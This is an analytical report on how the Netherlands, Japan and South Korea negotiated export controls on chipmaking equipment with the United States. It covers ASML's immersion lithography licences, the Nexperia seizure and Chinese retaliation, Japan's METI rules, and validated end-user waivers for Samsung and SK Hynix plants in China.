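Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. A machine using 193-nanometre light is controlled if the result is 45 nanometres or less, which requires an aperture above about 1.07. Immersion machines can exceed 1, the limit for a lens working in air, because they put water between the lens and the wafer. The test therefore separates immersion machines from older "dry" ones.

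The other test is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern on one it has already printed. Small misalignments spoil the result when a factory without EUV exposes the same layer several times. The order set the limit at 1.50 nanometres, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which are also immersion machines.

ASML published *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) on the day of the March announcement and told investors that it expected no material effect on its finances. The Dutch government forecast 24 licence applications at the outset and 20 a year after that. One licence can cover several machines and customers, so these figures don't show how many machines would need a licence.

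The Dutch gained about seven months between the reported agreement and the date the controls took effect. The ministry needed some of that time to draft the order and allow a minimum period before it applied. The Dutch also gained an exemption for the two older models. Schreinemacher described the choice of equipment as "surgical", or as precise as possible, and said it took account of fair international competition. It is unknown whether American negotiators had accepted that boundary in January, but they were dissatisfied with it by October.

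### The revoked licences

Deliveries of the newer machines continued after 1 September because the order required a licence and the government had granted some. In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i during 2023, and that a small number of Chinese customers had lost deliveries.

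Reuters' *ASML restricted from shipping some chip-making gear to China* (2024) reports that ASML had held licences to send three top-end DUV machines to Chinese firms. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), which also repeats a Bloomberg report that the government partly revoked the export licence under American pressure. ASML confirmed the revocation but not the pressure.

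Dutch News mentions a formal ban from 1 January 2024, and Fortune gives January as the start of the Dutch controls, but the published order contains no such date. The most likely explanation is that officials licensed deliveries until the end of December and intended to refuse them afterward, which would fit ASML's reference to a licence for 2023. If so, the Dutch kept deliveries going for four months after the control legally took effect, and for almost a year after the reported agreement.

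The revocation cut that period slightly short. The order already allowed the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results, so Washington probably did not have to offer much for this concession.

### Who should license the older machines?

On 17 October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some of the machines that the Dutch rule had left out. ASML said the American restriction covered certain "mid critical" immersion systems bound for a limited number of advanced factories. ASML, a Dutch company, now needed an American licence to ship the NXT:1970i and 1980i from the Netherlands to those factories.

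The new rule lowered the de minimis threshold to zero for these models when they were bound for factories that make advanced chips, which removed the obstacle of 2019. But it exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list.

The Dutch government took that option on 6 September 2024. Its *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) extended the earlier order to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government, rather than the US government, for licences to export the NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML called this a "technical change" with no effect on its financial outlook.

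The amendment is the best evidence that the Dutch valued control over licensing for its own sake. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, justified it by saying that the older machines could also help produce chips for advanced military uses. That was equally true a year earlier, when her predecessor left those machines out. The American claim to jurisdiction over them came between the two decisions. The Dutch then put roughly the same restriction under their own law, as a government concerned mainly with sovereignty would. ASML had no obvious reason to object, since it needed a licence either way to supply the factories Washington cared about.

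The Dutch licence requirement is formally broader than the American one it replaced, because it covers exports to any country outside the EU and to every kind of factory. How much it restricts exports depends a lot on how many licences the government grants. The government expected nine applications initially and then five a year.

The amendment took effect the day after publication. Klever said the haste was meant to spare the industry considerable disadvantages. The Dutch can therefore impose a control overnight when waiting would hurt their companies, so the long lead time in 2023 looks more like a choice.

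### Measuring tools and a European list

Klever announced the next extension of the export controls on 15 January 2025, about six weeks after Washington exempted Dutch exports from a new American rule. This time the companies had until 1 April, and the stated reason again concerned their interests, namely that the industry needed time to prepare. In the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025), she cited growing security risks from uncontrolled exports of the equipment and described the additions as very limited.

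The Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) covers inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less on a patterned wafer. It also covers certain tools that measure overlay to within half a nanometre, more deposition and cleaning equipment, and software that optimises the masks used in DUV lithography. The software and measurements help a factory get more out of machines it already has.

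A week later the prime minister, Dick Schoof, told an interviewer that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump. He also said that the two countries were "aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). These statements could both be true, because a government can share Washington's view of the threat and still want to decide for itself when to impose controls.

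The Netherlands also got part of the common European position it had wanted since 2023. On 15 November 2025, the EU added the newer immersion machines to its own control list, which applies in every member state. It had taken two years and eight months to adopt this part of the Dutch list, which was the least disputed. The Dutch government's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025), which adjusted Dutch law to match, shows which controls remained national: those on the NXT:1970i and 1980i category, the measuring and inspection tools, the mask software and some deposition equipment.

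### Servicing

Fortune, drawing on Bloomberg and Reuters, reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to make its companies stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls. The article doesn't include a Dutch reply. The published rules up to the end of 2025 contain no general ban on servicing.

In March 2023 a member of parliament asked how the Netherlands would stop chipmaking machines from reaching China through intermediaries. Schreinemacher (2023), in *De levering van chipmachines aan China*, answered in April that staff from the Netherlands would always be involved in setting up a machine and making it work, and that this work required export licences. She meant to reassure parliament about smuggling, but the licence requirement also gives the Dutch government influence over how well a machine runs after delivery.

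Since 2023 the Dutch rules have covered specially designed parts, along with the software and technology needed to use a controlled machine. In EU export law, "use" includes maintenance and repair. The 2025 amendment added equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1% or more. Officials could therefore limit upgrades and much of the repair work by refusing licences, without new legislation.

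How much servicing the Dutch government allows is unclear, because it doesn't comment on individual licences. It appears to have let most servicing continue, but this is inferred from the absence of a ban and from continued American demands for one, which the MATCH Act would write into law. The government's reasons are also undocumented. A ban would cut off existing customers and harm production of ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. Schreinemacher had told parliament that she wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of ordinary technology unnecessarily.

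Of the things the Dutch held back, this probably mattered most to Washington, because the controls on new sales don't stop Chinese factories from running the machines they already have.

### The Dutch reasons

Dutch ministers have defended their choices on four grounds, and the record supports some better than others.

The first is that licensing is a national decision. When a member of parliament suggested that judging sales case by case would turn each licence into "international horse-trading", Schreinemacher answered that her government judged every application on its own merits. The 2024 decision to take back licensing of the older machines fits this position. The revocation a few months earlier fits it less well, if Bloomberg was right about the American pressure.

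Ministers also insist that their rules are country-neutral. Schreinemacher said this was why her March letter had not mentioned China. Officials do consider the destination, but they also look at the product, the buyer and the intended use, because in her view the risk differs between sales to the same country. Neutrality allows the government to approve a machine for one Chinese factory and refuse it to another, and it probably makes the policy easier to defend in Beijing. But like all end-use controls, it depends on officials knowing what a factory really makes.

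A third reason is ASML's importance to the Dutch economy. The company was worth more than €110 billion in January 2020, and the December 2022 letter explicitly names the position of Dutch companies in the world chip industry as a factor in export policy. Yet ASML told investors in March 2023, January 2024 and September 2024 that the latest Dutch measure would not materially affect its finances. ASML had a reason to reassure investors, but three such statements in a row suggest that the government was conceding sales the company could afford to lose.

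The last reason is the wish for a common European position. Schreinemacher lobbied the European Commission and other member states from the start, while admitting that few of them had such machines to control. A shared rule would spread Chinese anger across the EU and prevent the trade from moving to a neighbour. But the Dutch acted nationally each time without waiting for one, so the lack of a European position can't explain much of the delay.

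The Dutch were also concerned about trade with China beyond ASML. In March 2023 the Chinese ambassador warned the Netherlands about the coming restrictions. Schreinemacher (2023), in *China*, responded that trade between the two countries had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and that she would keep explaining the policy to Beijing. Chinese retaliation was still only a threat then, but two and a half years later China did retaliate, over a company that makes some of the simplest chips on the market.

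### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes basic components such as transistors and logic chips, mostly for cars and consumer electronics. It employs more than 15,000 people, according to *Government intervention at Nexperia leads to concerns over chip shortages* (Hoefnagel, 2025). Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion.

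On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Production could continue. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), published on 12 October, cited "serious governance shortcomings" and the danger that Nexperia's products would become unavailable in an emergency. Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reports fears that the company's intellectual property would move to China.

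Separately, on 1 October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, held a closed hearing and found good reason to doubt Nexperia's management. That month it suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder, as a director and put almost all the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. Nexperia's senior European executives had brought the allegations against him.

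Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025) notes that the Dutch order came one day after Washington extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the extension threatened Nexperia's trade. The timing suggests a connection, but the Dutch government cited only its own reasons for the order.

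China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. This was effective because, although the company's European factories made wafers, about 70% of its shipments left from a plant in Dongguan that cut, packaged and tested the chips (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

Carmakers were alarmed within days. *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) reported concern about supplies to manufacturers and their parts makers, and ACEA, the European car industry's association, warned of shortages. By March 2026 the law firm CMS was describing a shortage that had affected the car industry worldwide, though it added that car companies had found solutions (*Europe's chip crisis*, 2026).

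The minister, Karremans, retreated in stages. On 6 November, in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he welcomed signs that supplies would resume and promised to take "appropriate steps on our part where necessary". On 19 November, fifty days after issuing the order, he suspended it. According to the Dutch government, he called China's measures to restore supplies "a show of goodwill" and described his own decision as a constructive step. Neither side published any agreed terms, but the sequence of events looks like an exchange.

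The court's measures stayed in place, and the conflict inside the company continued. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025, for which its court-appointed officials blame Wingtech and the local managers. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation, kept Zhang suspended and left the shares under administration, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

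In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment unit, along with their stakes in the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

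The Enterprise Chamber tightened its measures on 11 November 2026, ordering Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business or face fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court also allowed the officials to look for investors in a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and giving outsiders control of the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny preparing such a split. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive still considers a reunion possible.

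The companies' accounts give some idea of the cost. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue barely changed, at $2.04 billion, and it earned about $414 million before those losses. The losses are mostly write-downs that followed the split with the Chinese units, so they don't measure the cost of Beijing's export stop alone, and they don't include the costs to carmakers. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and it went from a profit of 1.5 billion yuan to a loss of 623 million yuan.

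The case is limited as evidence about chip controls because China was reacting to a government's intervention in a Chinese-owned company, which is a more direct provocation than a licence requirement for machines. But it showed that China can hurt European industry through cheap components that few officials had thought of as strategic, and that a Dutch minister would suspend a year-long order within weeks under that pressure. The Dutch are likely to estimate the risk of retaliation as higher in future because of it.

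The pressure did not visibly loosen the lithography controls. On 20 November 2025, the day after Karremans suspended his order, another member of the government signed the regulation that kept the Dutch licence requirement for exporting ASML's older immersion machines.

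## What did Japan obtain for its cooperation?

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023 and added to the list in May 2025. It gained an exemption from American rules that would otherwise have applied to its exporters, and it has not matched the American ban on servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. Journalists citing unnamed sources have reported two further gains, American help in securing minerals and the omission of a Chinese memory maker from the Entity List.

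### The July 2023 controls

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the successor to the ministry involved in the Toshiba case, published draft rules on 31 March 2023, two months after the reported agreement with Washington and The Hague. It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The first Dutch order took effect forty days later.

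Japan raised the number of chipmaking equipment categories that need an export licence from 10 to 33 (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Of the 23 new categories, 11 cover deposition, four lithography, three etching, three cleaning, one heat treatment and one inspection, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*.

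Some of these controls cost Japanese companies very little. Five of the categories cover equipment and supplies for EUV production, such as tools for making and inspecting EUV masks, which Chinese factories have little use for without an EUV machine. The list also includes wafer-coating machines, a market in which Tokyo Electron has a near-monopoly, but only those designed for EUV. It does not cover the coating machines that a Chinese factory would use with older lithography.

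Japan's controls on immersion DUV lithography went further than the Netherlands'. METI used the same resolution test as the Dutch, but its category, as translated by Nakagawa and colleagues, has no overlay test. It therefore appears to have covered every immersion machine from the start, whereas the Dutch left out two older models for another year. Japan had less to lose. Nikon's share of the lithography market had shrunk steadily during the 2010s, according to van Gerven's *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (2026).

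This looks like a concession on products that Japanese companies hardly sell, as the bargaining account would predict. The deposition and etching categories fit that account less well. Nakagawa and colleagues describe the new list as mostly equipment in which Japanese industry is strong, and TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports* cites a Bloomberg report that the range was broader than expected and affected ten Japanese companies.

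### A rule for every country

The licence requirement applies to all destinations, but the terms differ. An exporter shipping to a trusted country can obtain one bulk licence for many shipments. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*, 42 countries and territories have a simpler procedure, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. For China, the exporter needs either a separate licence for each shipment or a bulk licence limited to an existing customer. No bulk licence is available for North Korea.

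METI can therefore be strict or generous toward China without changing the rule. A Chinese factory that already buys from Tokyo Electron has an easier route to a license than a new factory does. Japan can also use licensing terms to single out a country that the equipment list doesn't name, as it showed in 2019 when it tightened its terms for South Korea.

METI minister Yasutoshi Nishimura told reporters in March 2023 that "we do not have one particular country in mind". TechHQ reports that he also denied coordinating the move with the United States. That denial is hard to accept, because Nakagawa and colleagues write that Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands for the restrictions, and *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, describes the three countries as acting in coordination.

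Japan may have had reasons beyond courtesy to Beijing for the neutral wording. An unnamed Japanese official felt "an odd discomfort" with American rules that name China, according to a Reuters interview cited by Verdict. The official said that Japan could not sanction a particular country unless that country was directly involved in a conflict, and that "all you need to do is control the item". The wording did not reassure China, whose foreign ministry, according to Asia Financial, responded to the March announcement by warning that turning trade and technology into weapons would hurt those who did it.

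The rule also broke with Japanese practice. *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors* points out that until 2023, Japan had put into domestic law only the restrictions found on multilateral control lists. Japan could therefore answer any American request for further controls by saying it would wait for agreement at Wassenaar. Giving up that answer may prove a larger concession than restricting equipment exports.

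The controls cost Tokyo Electron little at first. Fortune (2023) reported that China accounted for 43% of the company's sales in the quarter before December 2023, up from 24% a year earlier, and that the controls were affecting the company less than expected. Chinese factories were buying large amounts of older equipment that the rules did not cover. China's share may also have risen because customers elsewhere bought less, but a share of 43% would be unlikely if the company had been shut out of its main market.

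### The bargaining of 2024

The United States pressed Japan and the Netherlands to go further by stopping their companies from servicing restricted machines in China. In 2024 it also opened a parallel negotiation with both allies over new controls on memory, additional tools and particular Chinese companies.

The fullest account is Bloomberg's *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024). It reports that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly told their Japanese counterparts that China would retaliate severely if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that Beijing might cut off minerals that carmakers need.

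The evidence that China made some kind of threat is fairly good. The reporters cite several people familiar with the talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry did not deny it in its reply, which opposed luring other countries into a technology blockade. The evidence for a specific threat over minerals is weaker, because the article reports it as Toyota's fear and does not attribute it to any Chinese official. The fear was reasonable, since China had suspended rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 after a clash at sea and had restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023.

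The controls could also hurt Japanese companies that don't make chipmaking machines, such as Toyota. Tokyo Electron would lose sales, but retaliation might fall on another industry. A payment that satisfied Tokyo Electron would therefore have done nothing for Toyota, which also had influence over chip policy, partly because it had invested in TSMC's new chip campus in Kumamoto, in southern Japan.

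American negotiators seem to have understood this. According to Leonard and colleagues, they were working with Japanese officials on a plan to secure supplies of critical minerals as part of the talks. This is the closest thing to a documented side payment in the Japanese case. It would have reduced the damage from Chinese retaliation but not compensated Japan for lost sales. Their report describes a strategy under discussion and gives no sums or terms.

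Alongside the offer, Biden administration officials held the foreign direct product rule in reserve as a threat. One official told Bloomberg that Washington preferred diplomacy but would not rule the measure out. The same official said that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's planned resignation would not disturb the talks because the policy had support across the Japanese government, though an American negotiator had reason to say this whether or not it was true. Nikon asked for export rules that were fair to every company in the market, according to Taipei Times (2024), and was promoting a new lithography machine in China that complied with the existing rules.

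### Was CXMT a concession to Tokyo?

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and it is trying to make HBM. The Biden administration had considered adding CXMT to the Entity List. On 28 November 2024, BNN Bloomberg's *Japan's chip shares climb on hopes of lighter US curbs on China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the administration would not do so. The final rules, released on 2 December, added 140 Chinese entities but not CXMT.

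The omission is certain, but it is much less certain that Japan caused it. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls 'Under Pressure From Japan'* repeats a report in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Washington spared CXMT partly because of Japanese influence, since Tokyo Electron is one of CXMT's major suppliers. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, also credits Japan, citing sources in China's supply chain. People in that supply chain would know what CXMT buys from Tokyo Electron, but they are less well placed to know what Japanese officials said to American officials.

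Bloomberg, with better sources in Washington, did not credit Japan for CXMT's omission. *U.S. tightens curbs on China's access to AI memory, chip tools* (Hawkins, 2024) notes the omission but describes a different campaign, by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The three companies had argued for months that American sanctions on individual Chinese factories would hurt them unless allies imposed similar ones. Leaving out CXMT suited them too.

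Another difficulty with the story is that the December rules exempted Japan from their new foreign direct product controls on equipment, so listing CXMT would probably have restricted American toolmakers more than Japanese ones. Tokyo Electron might have picked up some of the American firms' orders. But Japanese officials could not be sure of the exemption while they were negotiating, and a listing would have given Washington a reason to ask Tokyo for a matching ban. Investors evidently expected Japanese firms to benefit from leniency. On the November report, shares in Tokyo Electron rose by as much as 10% and shares in Kokusai Electric, another toolmaker, by as much as 23%, although the report also mentioned that fewer of Huawei's suppliers would be listed.

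Japanese pressure is therefore a plausible contributing cause, but the claim that Washington traded CXMT for Tokyo's cooperation remains unproven. CXMT's omission from the blacklist mattered for AI because the same package stopped foreign companies from selling HBM to China, and CXMT was the country's most promising domestic producer. The package still constrained CXMT by tightening controls on machines needed to make advanced HBM, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

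### The additions of 2025

Japan proposed another set of controls in January 2025. They covered testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and some semiconductors, and were more technically specific than the earlier rules, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The controls took effect on 28 May.

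The Dutch government announced its own controls on measuring tools that same January. Both proposals came within two months of the American exemption. A US official told Hawkins that the exemption was meant to let allies enact comparable controls themselves. The sequence fits a bargain in which the United States limited its own jurisdiction and the allies then tightened their laws, but it also fits all three governments agreeing on which tools were dangerous.

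Japan was trying to stay on good terms with both the United States and China at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* reports that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba was preparing to meet President Trump on 7 February and had an informal invitation from China to attend the Asian Winter Games. Japanese sales of chipmaking tools to Chinese firms had reached a record the year before. In the six months to September 2024, China provided 45% of Tokyo Electron's revenue.

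Japan withheld much the same cooperation as the Dutch did. Rhodium Group judged in December 2024 that Japan and the Netherlands already controlled most of the tools in the new American rule, and that Washington might be seeking stricter licensing, including for repairs and spare parts. Almost a year later, McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told a congressional committee that neither country had fully matched the American controls on advanced Chinese factories, and that these factories could still obtain allied tools, components and servicing.

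Since 2023, Japanese exporters have needed a licence to provide technology for making or using the listed machines. METI could probably restrict a good deal of repair work by refusing those licences.

### Chinese retaliation in 2026

China has since imposed several trade measures on Japan, but most arose from a dispute about Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against the island, which Beijing claims as its territory.

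| Date in 2026 | Chinese measure | Ground that Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Ban on dual-use exports that could add to Japan's military capability | Japan's military build-up |
| 24 February | 20 Japanese companies on a control list, 20 on a watch list | "Remilitarization" |
| 29 June | 20 more entities on the control list, 20 more on the watch list | "Remilitarization" and nuclear ambitions |
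| 8 September | Deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane | Dumping that harms Chinese producers |

The control list is stricter than the watch list. It bars Chinese and foreign exporters from selling the named companies any Chinese-made dual-use item, according to ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026), an Associated Press report. The June additions include several divisions of Mitsubishi. The watch list includes parts of Fujitsu and Komatsu. Suppliers to companies on it need a special licence, a risk assessment and a written pledge that the goods will not be used for military purposes.

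These lists have little visible connection to chip controls. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) gives only military grounds for the June measures, and the Associated Press report names industrial groups, not specialist toolmakers. The timing also suggests little connection, since Japan's latest chip controls took effect in May 2025 and China's campaign began only after Takaichi's remark six months later.

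Dichlorosilane is harder to classify. Chipmakers use the gas to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Importers must pay a deposit while China's investigation continues, but the final duty could differ. The Associated Press counts the investigation among Beijing's measures against Japan, and Jiji Press' *Japan Urges China to Withdraw Antidumping Measures* (2026) also describes it as part of a broader campaign.

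Beijing's measure makes more sense as pressure over Taiwan combined with protection for Chinese chemical producers than as retaliation for chip controls. A chip material would be a natural target for such retaliation, but Beijing did not give that as a reason. The measure also makes a useful input more expensive for Chinese chipmakers, which would be an odd way to resist foreign limits on China's chip industry.

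Retaliation is a drawback of accepting a chip control only if Japan could avoid it by refusing, and punishment over Taiwan would come either way. Yet CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* reports that the January ban covers rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite. Japan therefore now faces a version of the retaliation Toyota feared in 2024, even though it has not agreed to the servicing ban that was expected to provoke it. CSIS found it unclear how Beijing would apply so broad a restriction.

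This could make Tokyo more or less willing to cooperate on chip controls. China has already used some of its strongest measures, so it has less left to threaten. But a country already short of minerals may be more anxious to avoid a second dispute. Much depends on whether Japan expects American help. The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026) reports that Tokyo had expected stronger support against the retaliation, and that analysts thought Washington had held back. Japan would therefore have less reason to rely on an American offer to protect its mineral supplies.

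The minister in charge of METI called China's January and February restrictions "entirely unacceptable" because they specifically target Japan. Japan can make that objection more comfortably because its own controls apply to every country.

### Silence on the MATCH Act

METI, Tokyo Electron and Nikon appear to have said little publicly about the further American demands of 2026. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (July 2026) leaves open whether Japan is willing to adopt American lists and servicing limits. *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese company that sells export-control software, reports that METI had made no new amendment aimed at chipmaking equipment by early October.

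Tokyo Electron's accounts give a better idea of what is at stake. China still provided 34.1% of the company's revenue in the year to March 2026. Sales of parts, maintenance and modifications brought in ¥626 billion worldwide, 16.3% more than the year before. If the Chinese share of those sales was also 34.1%, Chinese customers paid about ¥210 billion for parts and services that the MATCH Act could make subject to licensing. In public, Tokyo Electron has treated the loss of Chinese orders as a commercial matter. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected equipment for advanced chips to make up for the decline, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

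Nikon has less current business to lose. Van Gerven reports that it sold three dry argon-fluoride lithography machines and no immersion machines in its latest financial year. A countrywide ban on immersion machines would mainly limit its plans to win back that market.

One change to the bill did help Tokyo Electron. The original text would have banned sales to China of cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. TrendForce names Tokyo Electron among the companies most at risk from that ban. A House committee dropped it in April but kept the ban on immersion lithography, where ASML has far more to lose. The committee also lengthened the allies' deadline from 150 days to 240, though the Senate version still has 150. Japanese lobbying could explain the etching change, but American firms lead the etching market, and equipment suppliers in general had opposed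 the ban.

The Dutch have been much more open than the Japanese. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, raised the MATCH Act with Trump and with American legislators, and by late September he publicly expected a workable agreement, according to a Bloomberg report that Hamamoto cites. Dutch ministers have also defended their licensing policy in parliament. Japanese officials have mostly made their case in private, and their objections have reached the press through unnamed sources.

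Japan's quiet cooperation and the Netherlands' open resistance have produced similar terms. Both countries have the same American exemption, and neither has a matching ban on servicing. Quiet cooperation was not consistently faster, since Japan acted before the Netherlands in 2023 but its 2025 additions took effect eight weeks after the Dutch ones. If Japan did save CXMT, it may have gained something through discretion that the Dutch did not gain by resisting openly. Washington would also have found that concession easier to make, because neither government had to defend it in public.

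## Why does South Korea negotiate over its factories in China?

South Korea negotiates because its two memory companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, own large factories in China that run on American machines, and Washington can stop those machines from reaching the factories without any other government's agreement. Seoul is protecting plants its companies have already built, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments were mostly protecting sales to Chinese customers.

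The same two companies make more than four fifths of the world's HBM, which is critical to AI chips. But South Korea has much less freedom to use this as leverage than the Netherlands has with EUV machines. The companies' HBM factories in South Korea also depend on American tools, so the foreign direct product rule can cover what they make. If SK Hynix refused to supply Nvidia, it would lose its most valuable customer.

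### What the three plants make

| Plant | Owner | Product | Use in AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND flash memory | Storage in data centres |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | Ordinary working memory in servers |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, through its US subsidiary Solidigm | NAND flash memory and solid-state drives | Storage in data centres |

NAND keeps its data when the power is off, and AI data centres use it to store training data and saved copies of models. A NAND shortage would make data centres more expensive, but HBM is the memory that limits how fast a processor can calculate. Restricting the factories in Xi'an or Dalian would do little directly to hold back Chinese AI developers, who can buy storage from several suppliers, including China's own Yangtze Memory Technologies.

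SK Hynix's Wuxi plant is more closely tied to AI computing because it makes DRAM, the type of chip used in HBM. But SK Hynix makes its HBM in South Korea, and it produces the DRAM for recent versions with EUV machines, which no plant in China has.

The security concern is therefore indirect. The plants put advanced American tools in China, and their engineers can leave for Chinese competitors. Beijing could also interfere with the plants in a crisis, and Nexperia's loss of its Chinese subsidiaries suggests that a foreign owner might not be able to do much about it. But the plants supply customers worldwide. Analysts estimated around 2023 that Samsung's Xi'an plant made roughly 40% of its NAND and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant made a similar share of its DRAM, so closing either would have raised memory prices for American buyers too.

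### From one year to no end date

The American rules of 7 October 2022 restricted equipment for any factory in China that made NAND with 128 or more layers or DRAM at about 18 nanometres or finer. They applied to foreign-owned factories as well as Chinese ones, although BIS promised to judge foreign owners' applications case by case.

The companies got relief within days. BIS sent SK Hynix a letter allowing it and its suppliers to do what was "necessary to maintain current production" for one year, according to TechPowerUp (2022). The Korea Daily's *U.S. grants waiver to SK hynix for tech transfers to China* reports that this covered two DRAM factories in Wuxi. Samsung also received a one-year exemption. So did the Dalian plant, which Intel was still operating after agreeing to sell it to SK Hynix, according to Asia Business Daily.

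SK Hynix described its permission slightly more broadly than BIS did, saying it covered equipment for the "development and production" of DRAM. Developing new products is different from maintaining current production, and the companies argued with Washington over a similar distinction in 2026.

A year is a short time for a chip factory, which orders machines many months ahead and uses them for a decade or more. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the temporary permissions for Xi'an and Wuxi with a much broader one, based on a programme it created in 2007. The programme lets a named company, called a validated end user (VEU), receive listed items at a named factory without its suppliers applying for licences. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies decides which companies qualify.

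Both plants already had validated end-user status, Wuxi since 2010 and Xi'an since 2013, but *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) changed what they could receive. Samsung could now bring in everything it needed to develop or produce NAND at Xi'an, except EUV machines and their parts, software and technology. SK Hynix got the same terms for DRAM at Wuxi. The bureau also lifted its restrictions on American engineers supporting the two plants. The companies could use the items only for civil purposes, but the permission had no end date and did not forbid them to expand.

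BIS said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025). BIS granted South Korea probably the most generous carve-out any ally obtained, on the same day it claimed authority over some of ASML's older machines. Neither government disclosed anything South Korea gave in return.

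### The strings on American subsidies

Samsung and SK Hynix accepted a separate limit on their Chinese plants when they took subsidies for chip factories in the United States under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Act bars recipients from materially expanding advanced production in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the subsidy from a company that breaks this rule.

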